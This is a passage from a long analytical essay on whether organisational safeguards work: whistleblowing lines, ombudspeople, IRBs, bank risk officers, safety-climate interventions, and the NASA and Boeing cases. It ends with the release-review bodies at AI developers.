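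The gift experiment is sometimes relevant here but doesn't test the same thing. Koetz and Hudson found that strong punishment raised the rating from 5.2 to 5.6 when the code was unclear and colleagues misbehaved, and concluded that it backfires under those conditions. They suggest that participants saw harsh threats nobody carried out as proof that the policy was for show, or resented the threat to their freedom. But with fewer than 50 people in a typical group, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six.

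The study's statistical test compared the effect of colleagues' honesty under strong and weak punishment. About half of the difference came from participants with honest colleagues, for whom strong punishment slightly reduced the rating, as one would expect. The evidence that strong punishment backfired among participants with dishonest colleagues is therefore weak. The experiment also had no group without punishment, so it can't show whether a verbal warning is worse than no punishment.

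Crowding out is probably weaker in companies than at day-care centres. Employees already work for money and usually know that they can lose their jobs, so another penalty doesn't turn a favour into a transaction. A parent can also forget about a fine after paying it, whereas a warning stays on an employee's file and may keep her from being promoted. Even a mild reprimand therefore carries an implied threat of harsher penalties.

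The danger is probably greatest when a fixed financial penalty is the only consequence of a breach. The valve company's bonus scheme, which reserves a fifth of the bonus for complete test records, comes close to this. A manager with a $5,000 bonus would lose $1,000 for an incomplete record, and he may conclude that he can buy permission for that amount. The company could keep the deduction and avoid that impression by also refusing to ship any batch without a test record, since the manager would then gain nothing by accepting the deduction.

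## What committees, ombudspeople, reporting lines and risk officers achieve

A factory's rule against shipping valves without test records works only if somebody checks the records and can overrule a production manager who wants to ship anyway. Organisations use committees, ombudspeople, reporting lines and risk officers for this kind of work. Surveys of whole ethics programmes provide little evidence about them. In Kaptein's survey of nine components, for example, the ethics officer and the reporting line were only indirectly linked to less misconduct. Studies of each mechanism separately are more informative, but many measure something other than misconduct.

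### Reporting lines and lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The records came from a company that runs reporting lines for other firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

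An early report can plausibly prevent a lawsuit. If the valve company hears about a skipped test on Thursday, it can hold back the shipment instead of arguing with a customer's lawyer about compensation after a valve bursts. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, therefore treat a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

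However, the firms in the data already had a reporting line, so the results concern how much staff use one and can't show what happens when a company sets one up. Firms with busier lines were also typically older and more profitable, according to *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, the researchers' article on the website of NAVEX, the vendor that supplied the data. The line itself might contribute little if well-run firms get more reports because their managers welcome bad news, and fewer lawsuits because the same managers treat people fairly.

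Misconduct can also continue while lawsuits fall. A firm that hears about harassment early might dismiss the harasser or pay the victim to leave quietly. Either response could keep the case out of court, but the second leaves the harasser in his job.

The study is still useful to boards because many companies treat a lack of reports as success. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees about the line. In a 2014 survey that the article cites, nearly 30% of managers reported that their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

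### Whether anybody answers

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes tested whether reporting lines work by contacting nearly 250 firms about four cases of alleged misconduct. About one-fifth of the firms had obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or an e-mail address that bounced, according to ProMarket, quoting a working paper version of the study.

This is a poor result for something so easy to check. An employee who has spent weeks working up the courage to call may not try again. The result also means that some people who tell a survey their employer has a reporting line are describing one that doesn't work. But broken lines alone can't explain why studies find weak effects. If a working line reduced misconduct by 10% and a fifth of lines did nothing, the average reduction among companies with a line would still be 8%.

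Soltes's method is good at finding broken lines but can't show what happens inside a company after somebody answers, which may matter more. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment on reporting systems where punishment was mild and hesitant, which the paper describes as usual in practice. As the title indicates, such a system may do harm. One possible reason is that when reports lead only to light punishment, everyone learns how mild the consequences of misconduct are, much as people can come to treat a small fine as a price. The setting was artificial, so the result is a reason to test real systems rather than abolish them.

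### Why retaliation is hard to count

A company can badly underestimate the risk of reporting misconduct if it looks only at the share of reporters who suffered for it, because the people most at risk are the least likely to report. Suppose 100 employees each witness an offence. Seventy could report it safely, but the other 30 would lose a promotion for doing so. If everybody judged the danger correctly, only the 70 would report and the company would find no retaliation. If five of the 30 wrongly thought they were safe and reported too, 5 of 75 reporters would suffer, or 7%. In both cases, 30% of the witnesses would lose a promotion if they reported.

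A better survey would ask everyone who saw misconduct, including those who kept quiet, what they expected to happen if they reported it. Those expectations determine whether people use the reporting line, even when they are wrong.

People who report misconduct anonymously can still be identified. At the valve company, the production manager told only one engineer to skip the test, so he would know who had reported it. Many of the most valuable reports probably have this problem, since serious misconduct often has very few witnesses. The law can help by deterring retaliation. U4 notes that a European Union directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to have both an internal reporting channel and a policy for protecting whistleblowers. But an engineer may find it hard to prove that she missed a promotion because of her report.

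### What an ombudsperson can and cannot do

An ombudsperson can advise the engineer before she takes that risk. The engineer can describe the order and decide afterwards whether to complain. The ombudsperson normally tells nobody that she came, keeps no file on her for the company and passes on information only with her permission. The usual exception is an imminent risk of serious harm, which an untested pressure valve might well pose.

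An ombudsperson's promise of confidentiality is more credible when they are independent. If they worked for the production manager or the legal department, their superiors could press them for the names of people who had raised concerns. Ombudspeople therefore usually report to the top of the organisation and have no other management duties.

Ombudspeople generally cannot order a test or discipline anybody. But an ombudsperson who hears about skipped tests from four engineers can warn the plant director of a pattern without identifying any of them. This could be more useful than four complaints to different supervisors, each of whom might treat the problem as isolated.

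Confidentiality also means that a conversation with an ombudsperson usually doesn't count as a formal complaint, so the company may later be able to argue that nobody informed it. A similar argument worked for Publix in its harassment case. An ombudsperson should explain this risk at the first meeting.

### Why the benefits are hard to measure

The features that make an ombudsperson safe to approach also make the work hard to evaluate. There may be no case files to compare, and a problem solved early may leave no trace. The number of formal complaints is also an unreliable measure, because an ombudsperson might reduce it by settling disputes or raise it by giving nervous employees the confidence to complain.

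The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, commissioned *A Reappraisal*, a study of federal ombuds offices. Houk, Rowe and colleagues (2016) surveyed the offices, examined several in detail, analysed the law and set out to develop a framework for comparing offices. *ACUS Finalizes Recommendation on Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (Ombuds Blog, 2016) reports that ACUS found "ample evidence of benefits to agencies and the public" and urged Congress and the President to support more such offices.

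This evidence shows fairly well what ombudspeople do and why agencies value them, but it is weak evidence about their effect on misconduct, because people who run an office have an interest in thinking well of it, and case studies of existing offices can't show how the agencies would have fared without them.

A large agency could learn more about what ombudspeople achieve by introducing them at half of its regional offices, chosen at random, and at the others two years later. In the meantime, it could survey all staff anonymously about what misconduct they had seen and whether anyone had dealt with it. This would preserve confidentiality because the researchers would not need to know who had visited an ombudsperson.

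### Ethics committees

Good evidence that ethics committees reduce misconduct is hard to find. Kaptein's survey didn't separate committees from ethics officers, so it can't show the effect of committees alone. Simply comparing companies with and without a committee would also be unreliable, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

The argument for a committee is that several people deliberating together should notice more than one person would and be harder to intimidate. But its members may all owe their positions to the same chief executive, and a committee that meets four times a year depends heavily on what managers put on its agenda. Wells Fargo's board had a risk committee, yet for years the board didn't know how many employees the bank had dismissed.

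Committees that review medical research have a much longer public record. They are also the usual model for proposals to review AI projects in advance.

### The undercover test of research boards

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) examines studies on human subjects before they begin. Congress made these boards a condition of federal research funding in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left men with syphilis untreated. An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist. Members may not review studies in which they have a conflict of interest.

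Most early boards belonged to universities or hospitals. Independent boards, which have no tie to the institution doing the research, have since taken over much of the work. To test these independent boards, investigators from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Official guidance would have classed the device as posing a significant risk.

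They sent their plan to three independent boards. One asked for little more than a consent form in simpler language, then approved the study unanimously. The board recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already cleared it. Nobody on the board checked the FDA's public database or asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

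The second board did ask for them, and the third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. Both raised so many technical points that the investigators gave up, and a member of the third board later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". These two boards were good at judging the plan but not at checking who had sent it, and none of the three questioned the forged licence or the invented CV.

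ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies Coast IRB, of Colorado, as the board that approved the study. Coast, which had advertised its speed and a "triple check" for quality, later closed.

The investigators deliberately chose boards that asked for little initial paperwork, so one approval in three doesn't estimate how many boards are careless. But a dishonest company would probably choose the same way. If only one board in ten would approve a dangerous study, a company that could try ten boards in turn would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that would approve it. The protection then depends more on the most lenient board than on the average one, unless boards share their rejections or someone other than the company assigns the reviewer. Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat addressed much the same problem.

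The investigators also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it the plans for a new site in a trial of invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the fake board in its online directory. At the time, three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month, and the department didn't check whether the information was true.

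### Decades without a measure of success

Fourteen years later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examined the system again. It covers about 2,300 boards and concludes that the two responsible federal agencies had never assessed how well the boards protect people. The department's inspector general had recommended work on ways to measure this in 1998, and a presidential commission did so in 2011.

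Inspections test whether a board follows the regulations, not whether its decisions make research safer, and they are rare. The department's research protection office inspected an average of seven boards a year from 2010 to 2021, less than 1% of those it oversees, while the FDA averaged 133. Both chose which boards to inspect using registration data that contained serious errors. For example, one organisation with eight boards had entered the total number of studies reviewed by all eight as the figure for each board.

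Some of the difficulty in isolating a board's contribution is real, because the researchers, the sponsor and the hospital also act as safeguards. Officials once considered a national database of adverse events, meaning medical harm that occurs during a study, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be a valid measure of a board's performance. Studies overseen by a cancer hospital's board might have a high rate of adverse events because the subjects are very ill, even if the board reviews every study well.

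Researchers have proposed other measures, including surveys of research subjects, peer audits of board meetings and mock studies with known faults. GAO's undercover test, in effect a mock study, separated careful boards from a careless one at little cost. A regulator could send the same flawed plan to 50 randomly chosen boards each year and publish the share that caught each fault. This would measure how well boards spot problems, though not how many injuries they prevent.

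According to GAO's later updates, the agencies consulted experts and held public meetings on how to measure effectiveness, but didn't adopt any new approach. GAO still closed its recommendation as implemented because the consultation met the recommendation's intent. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

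### Whether review deters bad proposals

Defenders of prior review argue that its main benefit comes before researchers submit anything. Because they know a board will read their plans, researchers drop the worst ideas and fix others. If so, this benefit doesn't appear in the board's records, and a board that rejects very little may be doing an excellent job.

The argument is reasonable, and it makes rejection rates nearly useless as a measure. Suppose two towns each have 100 researchers with plans, 20 of which are dangerous. In the first town, a strict board's reputation leads 15 of the 20 to drop their plans, so the board receives 85 proposals and rejects four of the five dangerous ones. In the second, a lax board deters nobody, receives all 100 proposals and rejects five dangerous ones. Both boards reject about 5% of proposals, but the strict board lets through one dangerous plan and the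 lax board lets through 15.

| | Strict board | Lax board |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans dropped before review | 15 | 0 |
| Proposals received | 85 | 100 |
| Proposals rejected | 4 | 5 |
| Rejection rate | 4.7% | 5% |
| Dangerous studies that go ahead | 1 | 15 |

The undercover test provides a little evidence of deterrence. The investigators abandoned their applications to the two careful boards because they couldn't answer the questions. A real company that couldn't support its claims might also give up, or it might go to a board like Coast instead, so deterrence works only if applicants expect every available board to be careful.

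The same defence could excuse a board that achieves nothing, so it needs to be tested. The revised federal rules exempt more types of study from review, so researchers could test it by comparing the plans and consent forms for those studies before and after the change. If their quality fell once boards no longer had to review them, that would be decent evidence that review had been improving them. However, the exempt studies are mostly low-risk, so the result might not apply to dangerous ones.

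Prior review can also deter good research. A scientist with a safe and useful idea may drop it to avoid months of paperwork. A full assessment of prior review would have to count these losses as well as the harm prevented.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks offer better data, because their losses become public. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From public filings for 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how much importance each company gave to managing risk:

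| Part of the index | How common it was |
|---|---|
| A chief risk officer for the whole company | 81% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five highest paid | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's | 31% on average |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 44% |

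Each case is one company in one year. The pay figure excludes shares and options, and is partly an estimate because companies must disclose pay only for their five highest earners. Ellul and Yerramilli derived the weights for the six parts statistically, from how the parts vary together.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% over the whole period. Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. A company one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk. The differences in profits and returns were much larger, but Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of any of these crisis-year differences.

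The same link appeared over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5–13% lower tail risk the next year, depending on the method. That would reduce a typical fall of 4.7% to 4.1–4.4%, which is useful to a bank but not enough to make a reckless one safe.

### Cautious banks or effective officers

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself at other times and still found a link between giving the risk officer more status and taking fewer risks. This comparison removes permanent differences in culture, such as a cautious bank doing both. It doesn't rule out a change in a bank's attitude to risk, because a new chief executive who wants to reduce risk might sell dangerous assets and promote the risk officer in the same year.

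They therefore looked for a source of change that the bank did not control. Many banks had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The researchers used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score, and again found that higher scores went with lower tail risk. This method works only if improvements at similar banks affected a bank's risk solely through its own risk management. That assumption is debatable, since banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar regulators. The evidence that strong risk management helps is moderately good, but much weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

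It is less clear which part of the index matters. Higher relative pay for the risk officer before the crisis was associated mainly with better profits during it. An experienced and active risk committee was associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better returns. But in the analysis that followed each company over the longer period, neither measure by itself was significantly linked to tail risk. A company therefore can't count on any benefit from raising its risk officer's salary alone.

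The title of chief risk officer doesn't achieve much either. By 2008 every company in the sample had someone in that role or an equivalent one, including the companies that did badly. Banks also didn't reliably learn from experience. Those with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than the others in the following years, and didn't strengthen it any faster.

Tail risk also differs from misconduct. Most of the bets that ruined banks in 2008 were legal, and a bank can cheat its customers steadily without a sudden fall in its share price. A risk officer who protects shareholders from large losses may have no reason to object to a profitable fraud that nobody is likely to discover. The study is better evidence on whether somebody inside a company can restrain colleagues who earn bonuses by taking risks, a task similar to preventing misconduct.

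### What effective bodies have in common

The evidence is strongest for reliable information as a safeguard, mainly because of the trial of independent audits in Gujarat. The research boards that asked for the underlying documents resisted a study that the more trusting board approved. But information isn't sufficient, since misconduct continued at Wells Fargo despite years of reports about its sales practices.

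Extra inspections in Gujarat achieved little without more costly penalties, which is also reasonable evidence that somebody has to act on the information. It is less certain that staff need to see the follow-up, but it seems likely because people in the gift experiment judged the risk of punishment partly by how colleagues behaved. A company that disciplines a manager in secret may deter only him. It could publish short accounts of closed cases without names, although in a small plant everyone would know who was involved.

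Giving these bodies the authority to stop a project plausibly helps, but this is largely untested. Coast had the same legal power to reject a study as the two boards that resisted it, so the power alone is clearly not enough. None of these studies compares similar bodies with and without a veto. The best argument for a veto is that an unanswered question then delays the people who want to go ahead. A medical researcher, for example, can't start a study until a board approves it. But when an ombudsperson raises a question about a batch of valves, the batch still ships on schedule unless somebody intervenes.

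The case for giving risk officers direct access to the board rests on indirect evidence. The bank index covers the risk officer's rank and how active the board's committee is, but not whether the officer and the committee ever speak without the chief executive present. The Wells Fargo case shows why they should, since a divisional risk officer there helped keep the directors uninformed.

Protection for staff has the least direct evidence of these features, although almost every guide recommends it. Fear of retaliation plausibly keeps people quiet, but the studies of reporting lines, review boards and banks did not test whether protection reduces misconduct. High rank may protect a risk officer from a trader's anger, but it doesn't make her independent if the chief executive can dismiss her or if half her pay depends on the profits she is supposed to question.

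## Whether an ethical culture can be built and kept under pressure

Formal mechanisms depend partly on culture, because even a risk officer with high rank and access to the board needs colleagues who take her objections seriously. But a company can rely on its culture only if it can create a good one on purpose and keep it through deadlines, rapid growth and changes of leadership.

Good trials of attempts to build an ethical culture are hard to find. The bank that improved after ethics training, for example, had no comparison group. Researchers who study industrial accidents have run better trials. They measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much priority managers really give safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed.

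### Safety climate as a stand-in for ethical culture

Safety climate is the well-measured concept closest to ethical culture. Both depend on what staff expect their managers to reward. In a typical safety climate questionnaire, workers report whether their supervisor wants them to ignore the rules when pressure builds up. Kaptein similarly asks about the example supervisors set. Safety researchers can also compare the answers with injuries or with hazards that outside inspectors find, whereas most studies of ethical culture rely on the misconduct employees say they have seen.

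However, unsafe acts differ from dishonest ones. A worker who leaves off his goggles does it in plain view, mainly endangers himself and gains little except comfort, while someone who falsifies a sales record tries to hide it and gains money at another person's expense. An attentive supervisor can deal with missing goggles much more easily than with false records, especially if the false records increase her own bonus. The skipped burst test resembles both, because it breaks a safety rule but endangers customers, and a manager orders it.

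People need persuading to protect themselves. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, cite a National Safety Council figure that failure to use protective gear accounts for about 40% of work accidents. They explain that working safely is immediately slower and less comfortable, while the benefit is avoiding a rare injury that most people think will never happen to them. Each shortcut that causes no injury makes the next one more tempting.

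### Feedback for supervisors

Dov Zohar, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, tried to change this balance through supervisors, because workers notice a supervisor's approval or disapproval at once. In Zohar (2002), *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, interviewers repeatedly asked workers at a metal-processing plant about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors learned how often their conversations had dealt with safety. Their own managers saw the same figures and told them that safety was a high priority.

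The share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback but did not change in the 18 comparison groups. Injuries are a more convincing outcome than attitudes, although workers whose supervisors suddenly care about safety might become reluctant to report minor injuries.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method with 556 workers at an oil refinery, a dairy plant, and a plant that made pasta and baked goods. Supervisors received feedback for three months, and observers continued to record unsafe acts for four months afterwards. In the refining section of the oil plant, the share of conversations that were about safety rose from about 35% to 70%, and unsafe behaviour fell from about 20% to almost nothing.

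The dairy plant improved less. By the end, supervisors there brought up safety in nearly half of their conversations, compared with 15% at the start, but the rate of unsafe behaviour was still almost 30%. Jamming doors open improved the least because it took the most effort to give up: a worker with a cart or forklift otherwise had to stop twice at every door. This is discouraging for ethics, since people often gain much more from misconduct than a few seconds saved at a door.

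At the refinery and the dairy, supervisors talked about safety even more after the feedback ended. Zohar and Luria took this as a sign that senior managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. But they describe no comparison groups at the three plants, so other changes could have contributed. They also found strong correlations between supervisors' conversations and workers' behaviour. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two things that change steadily over the same months will correlate.

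### A randomised trial in a factory

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a stronger test at a heavy manufacturing company with 26 teams. The researchers chose 13 supervisors at random to receive feedback. One supervisor, who was about to retire, refused, so they swapped his team with a randomly chosen team from the comparison group.

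Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor when they last spoke. Supervisors in the feedback group saw their average scores in two private sessions, six weeks apart, and set themselves targets. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training.

| Average score | Feedback teams, before | Feedback teams, after | Other teams, before | Other teams, after |
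|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Workers' own safe behaviour, self-reported (1–5) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Perceived workload (1–5) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Outside auditors' rating of protection from hazards (1–10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The auditors' ratings are the best evidence, because the two auditors did not know which teams had received feedback. The workers' answers are weaker evidence, because many of the safety climate questions were about the supervisors whom the feedback was meant to change. The improvement in the ratings is surprisingly large for two sessions of 30–45 minutes. Small trials often overestimate effects, so a larger trial would probably find a smaller benefit.

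Supervisors in the feedback group also put much less emphasis on speed, with ratings falling from 2.3 to 1.4 on a three-point scale. This may explain why their workers felt less overloaded. However, Zohar and Polachek did not measure output, and if production slowed, a plant director with late orders might soon tell supervisors to push harder again. The study of three plants reported no loss of productivity, but it had no comparison group.

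Zohar and Polachek planned a follow-up after a year but cancelled it because the company changed owners. They heard in casual conversations that the effect had lasted for at least some participants. A proper measurement would have been unusually valuable, because an ethical culture has to last through changes such as a new owner.

They suggest that the same method could improve ethics. It might work with supervisors who would rather follow the rules but talk mostly about deadlines out of habit. But a supervisor who profits from misconduct could praise integrity for twelve weeks and change nothing else. A trial at the valve company would therefore need an outcome that doesn't depend on what anyone says, such as the share of shipped batches that were actually burst-tested.

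### Why growth is a problem

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that a company's overall safety climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own group. Groups in the same company differed because supervisors had discretion in how they applied formal procedures. Cabana and Kaptein's survey of ethical culture found a similar pattern.

If culture depends on each supervisor, a company has to rebuild it in every new team. Suppose the valve company has 20 good supervisors and doubles in size within a year. It then needs 20 more. If it promotes the people with the best shipping figures, half of its engineers may work for someone who sees the burst test as a nuisance, even if the original teams are as careful as ever.

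The evidence that companies can create a better climate also comes from few researchers. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, by Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, refers to only "a handful" of studies that tested attempts to do this, mostly through supervisors. It lists eight, and Zohar took part in three of them.

### Safety climate and later injuries

A better climate is useful only if it prevents harm. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, compared many possible influences on safety. Workers' knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with how safely they behaved, but their group's safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries.

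Many such studies, however, measured the climate after the injuries had happened, so the injuries may explain the poor climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined each direction separately. The correlation between a group's climate and its later injuries was −0.24 across 11 sets of results, while the correlation between injuries and the later climate was −0.29 across 10 others. These correlations are too close to show that one direction matters more.

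A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the differences in injuries between groups. That is still useful, because injuries are rare and depend heavily on luck and the type of work. The strength of the link varied so much that it could be close to zero in some workplaces. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than any other part of the climate.

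Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. A survey from January may no longer describe the company in December if its managers, equipment or deadlines have changed. The result is a reason for a board not to rely on an old survey, though it doesn't prove that good climates decay, since bad ones may also have improved.

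### How a warning becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a culture that deteriorated without anyone intending it. She examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold weather, and hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

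Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. The design did not allow for such damage, so the first case was a clear warning. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. When the shuttle returned safely, the flight seemed to confirm their analysis. They then judged later damage by what they had already accepted rather than by the original design.

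Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing terrible has followed from it. Zohar and Luria describe a similar process in a worker who gets away with shortcuts, but here a whole organisation learns the wrong lesson, and its paperwork may be in order. Vaughan thought that most of the managers had followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

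The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, a risk nobody would knowingly accept, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 38% (0.96^24).

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. The engineers were able to raise their concerns with people in authority, but they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when a cautious organisation would have required proof that it was safe.

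### Columbia, seventeen years later

NASA had strong reason to improve its culture after Challenger. It redesigned the joint, and a presidential commission told it to set up an independent safety office. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, again killing seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing and made a hole that let in hot gas on the return.

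The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The design rules did not permit the shuttle to shed foam, yet it had done so on more than 80% of the flights for which pictures existed. Managers had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. Vaughan advised the Board, which drew the parallel with Challenger.

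The Board also criticised the schedule. NASA had promised to launch an important part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down the days. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue them.

The safety office NASA created after Challenger lacked the independence the commission had wanted. Many safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, and the Board found that they contributed little to the crucial decisions. It recommended a separate technical authority, with its own budget, to control any exception to the design rules, so it evidently did not think better attitudes would be enough.

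The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reforms worked. It flew 22 more times without another fatal accident before NASA retired it in 2011. But two of the first 113 flights had ended in fatal accidents. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three even if nothing had changed.

### Boeing's safety culture

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then required the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to appoint an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024.

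The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had introduced new safety policies after the crashes, but many employees did not understand their part in them. The panel also found confusion about how the company's several reporting channels worked, which might discourage staff from using them. A reorganisation had given more protection to Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still retaliate against them through pay or furlough rankings, which concerned the panel.

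The previous month, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. That year the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the inspectors to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The production manager at the valve company asks the engineer for something very similar.

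Boeing appointed a new chief executive in August 2024 and revised its training and inspections. It said employees had submitted over 500% more reports in early 2024 than a year earlier, which could reflect more trust, more problems or more publicity. In October 2025 the FAA let the company raise 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 a month. This suggests the regulator saw some improvement in manufacturing, but it doesn't show that an inspector can now safely refuse a manager.

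### Neglected cultures or fragile ones

Supporters of implicit mechanisms can reply that NASA and Boeing neglected their cultures. On this view, an organisation has to maintain its culture, and a failure after neglect doesn't prove that implicit mechanisms are a bad safeguard. Supporters can also point out that commissions investigate disasters, so a company whose engineers calmly delay a shipment under pressure rarely becomes a famous case.

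This is a fair objection to drawing general conclusions from two organisations, but it becomes impossible to refute if every failure counts as proof of neglect. Many commentators say that Boeing had a strong engineering culture until it merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft manufacturer, in 1997. If they are right, the culture was good but did not survive new leaders with other priorities. Neglect is most likely when money is short or deadlines are tight, which is when a company most needs the safeguard.

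To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure cultures before and throughout a crisis. For example, they could give feedback to supervisors at 60 factories for a year, then continue it at a randomly chosen half. Over the next five years, some factories would get new owners or more orders than they could easily handle. If safety at these factories declined mainly where the feedback had stopped, neglect would be the better explanation. If it declined about as much where the feedback had continued, culture would look fragile even with regular maintenance.

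The researchers could not rely on surveys alone to detect the decline, because staff who have come to accept a damaged seal or a missing test may sincerely say that their managers put safety first. Outside auditors would have to compare each factory's practice with its original standards, including any it had since relaxed.

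## Review boards and board committees at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI have review bodies that judge whether a model is safe enough to release and sometimes whether to continue training it. The people who build a model may get used to its faults, as NASA's managers got used to foam breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank. A good review body would still apply the company's original standards, but only if its members see the evidence and can hold a model back.

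### Who sits on them and what they can stop

OpenAI has one review body among its staff and another among its directors. The staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of internal safety leaders appointed by executives. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the group reads reports on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. It then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the group's role may change.

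OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could demand more safeguards or halt a release. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, likewise reports that the committee has the final say on new models.

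Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop one of the main methods for training chatbots, joined the committee in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't fill the committee only with people who approve of its work. But he also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard his appointment doesn't meet.

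Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually elect a majority of its board. They cannot block a model release themselves, and replacing directors is a slow way to influence a launch that may be days away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

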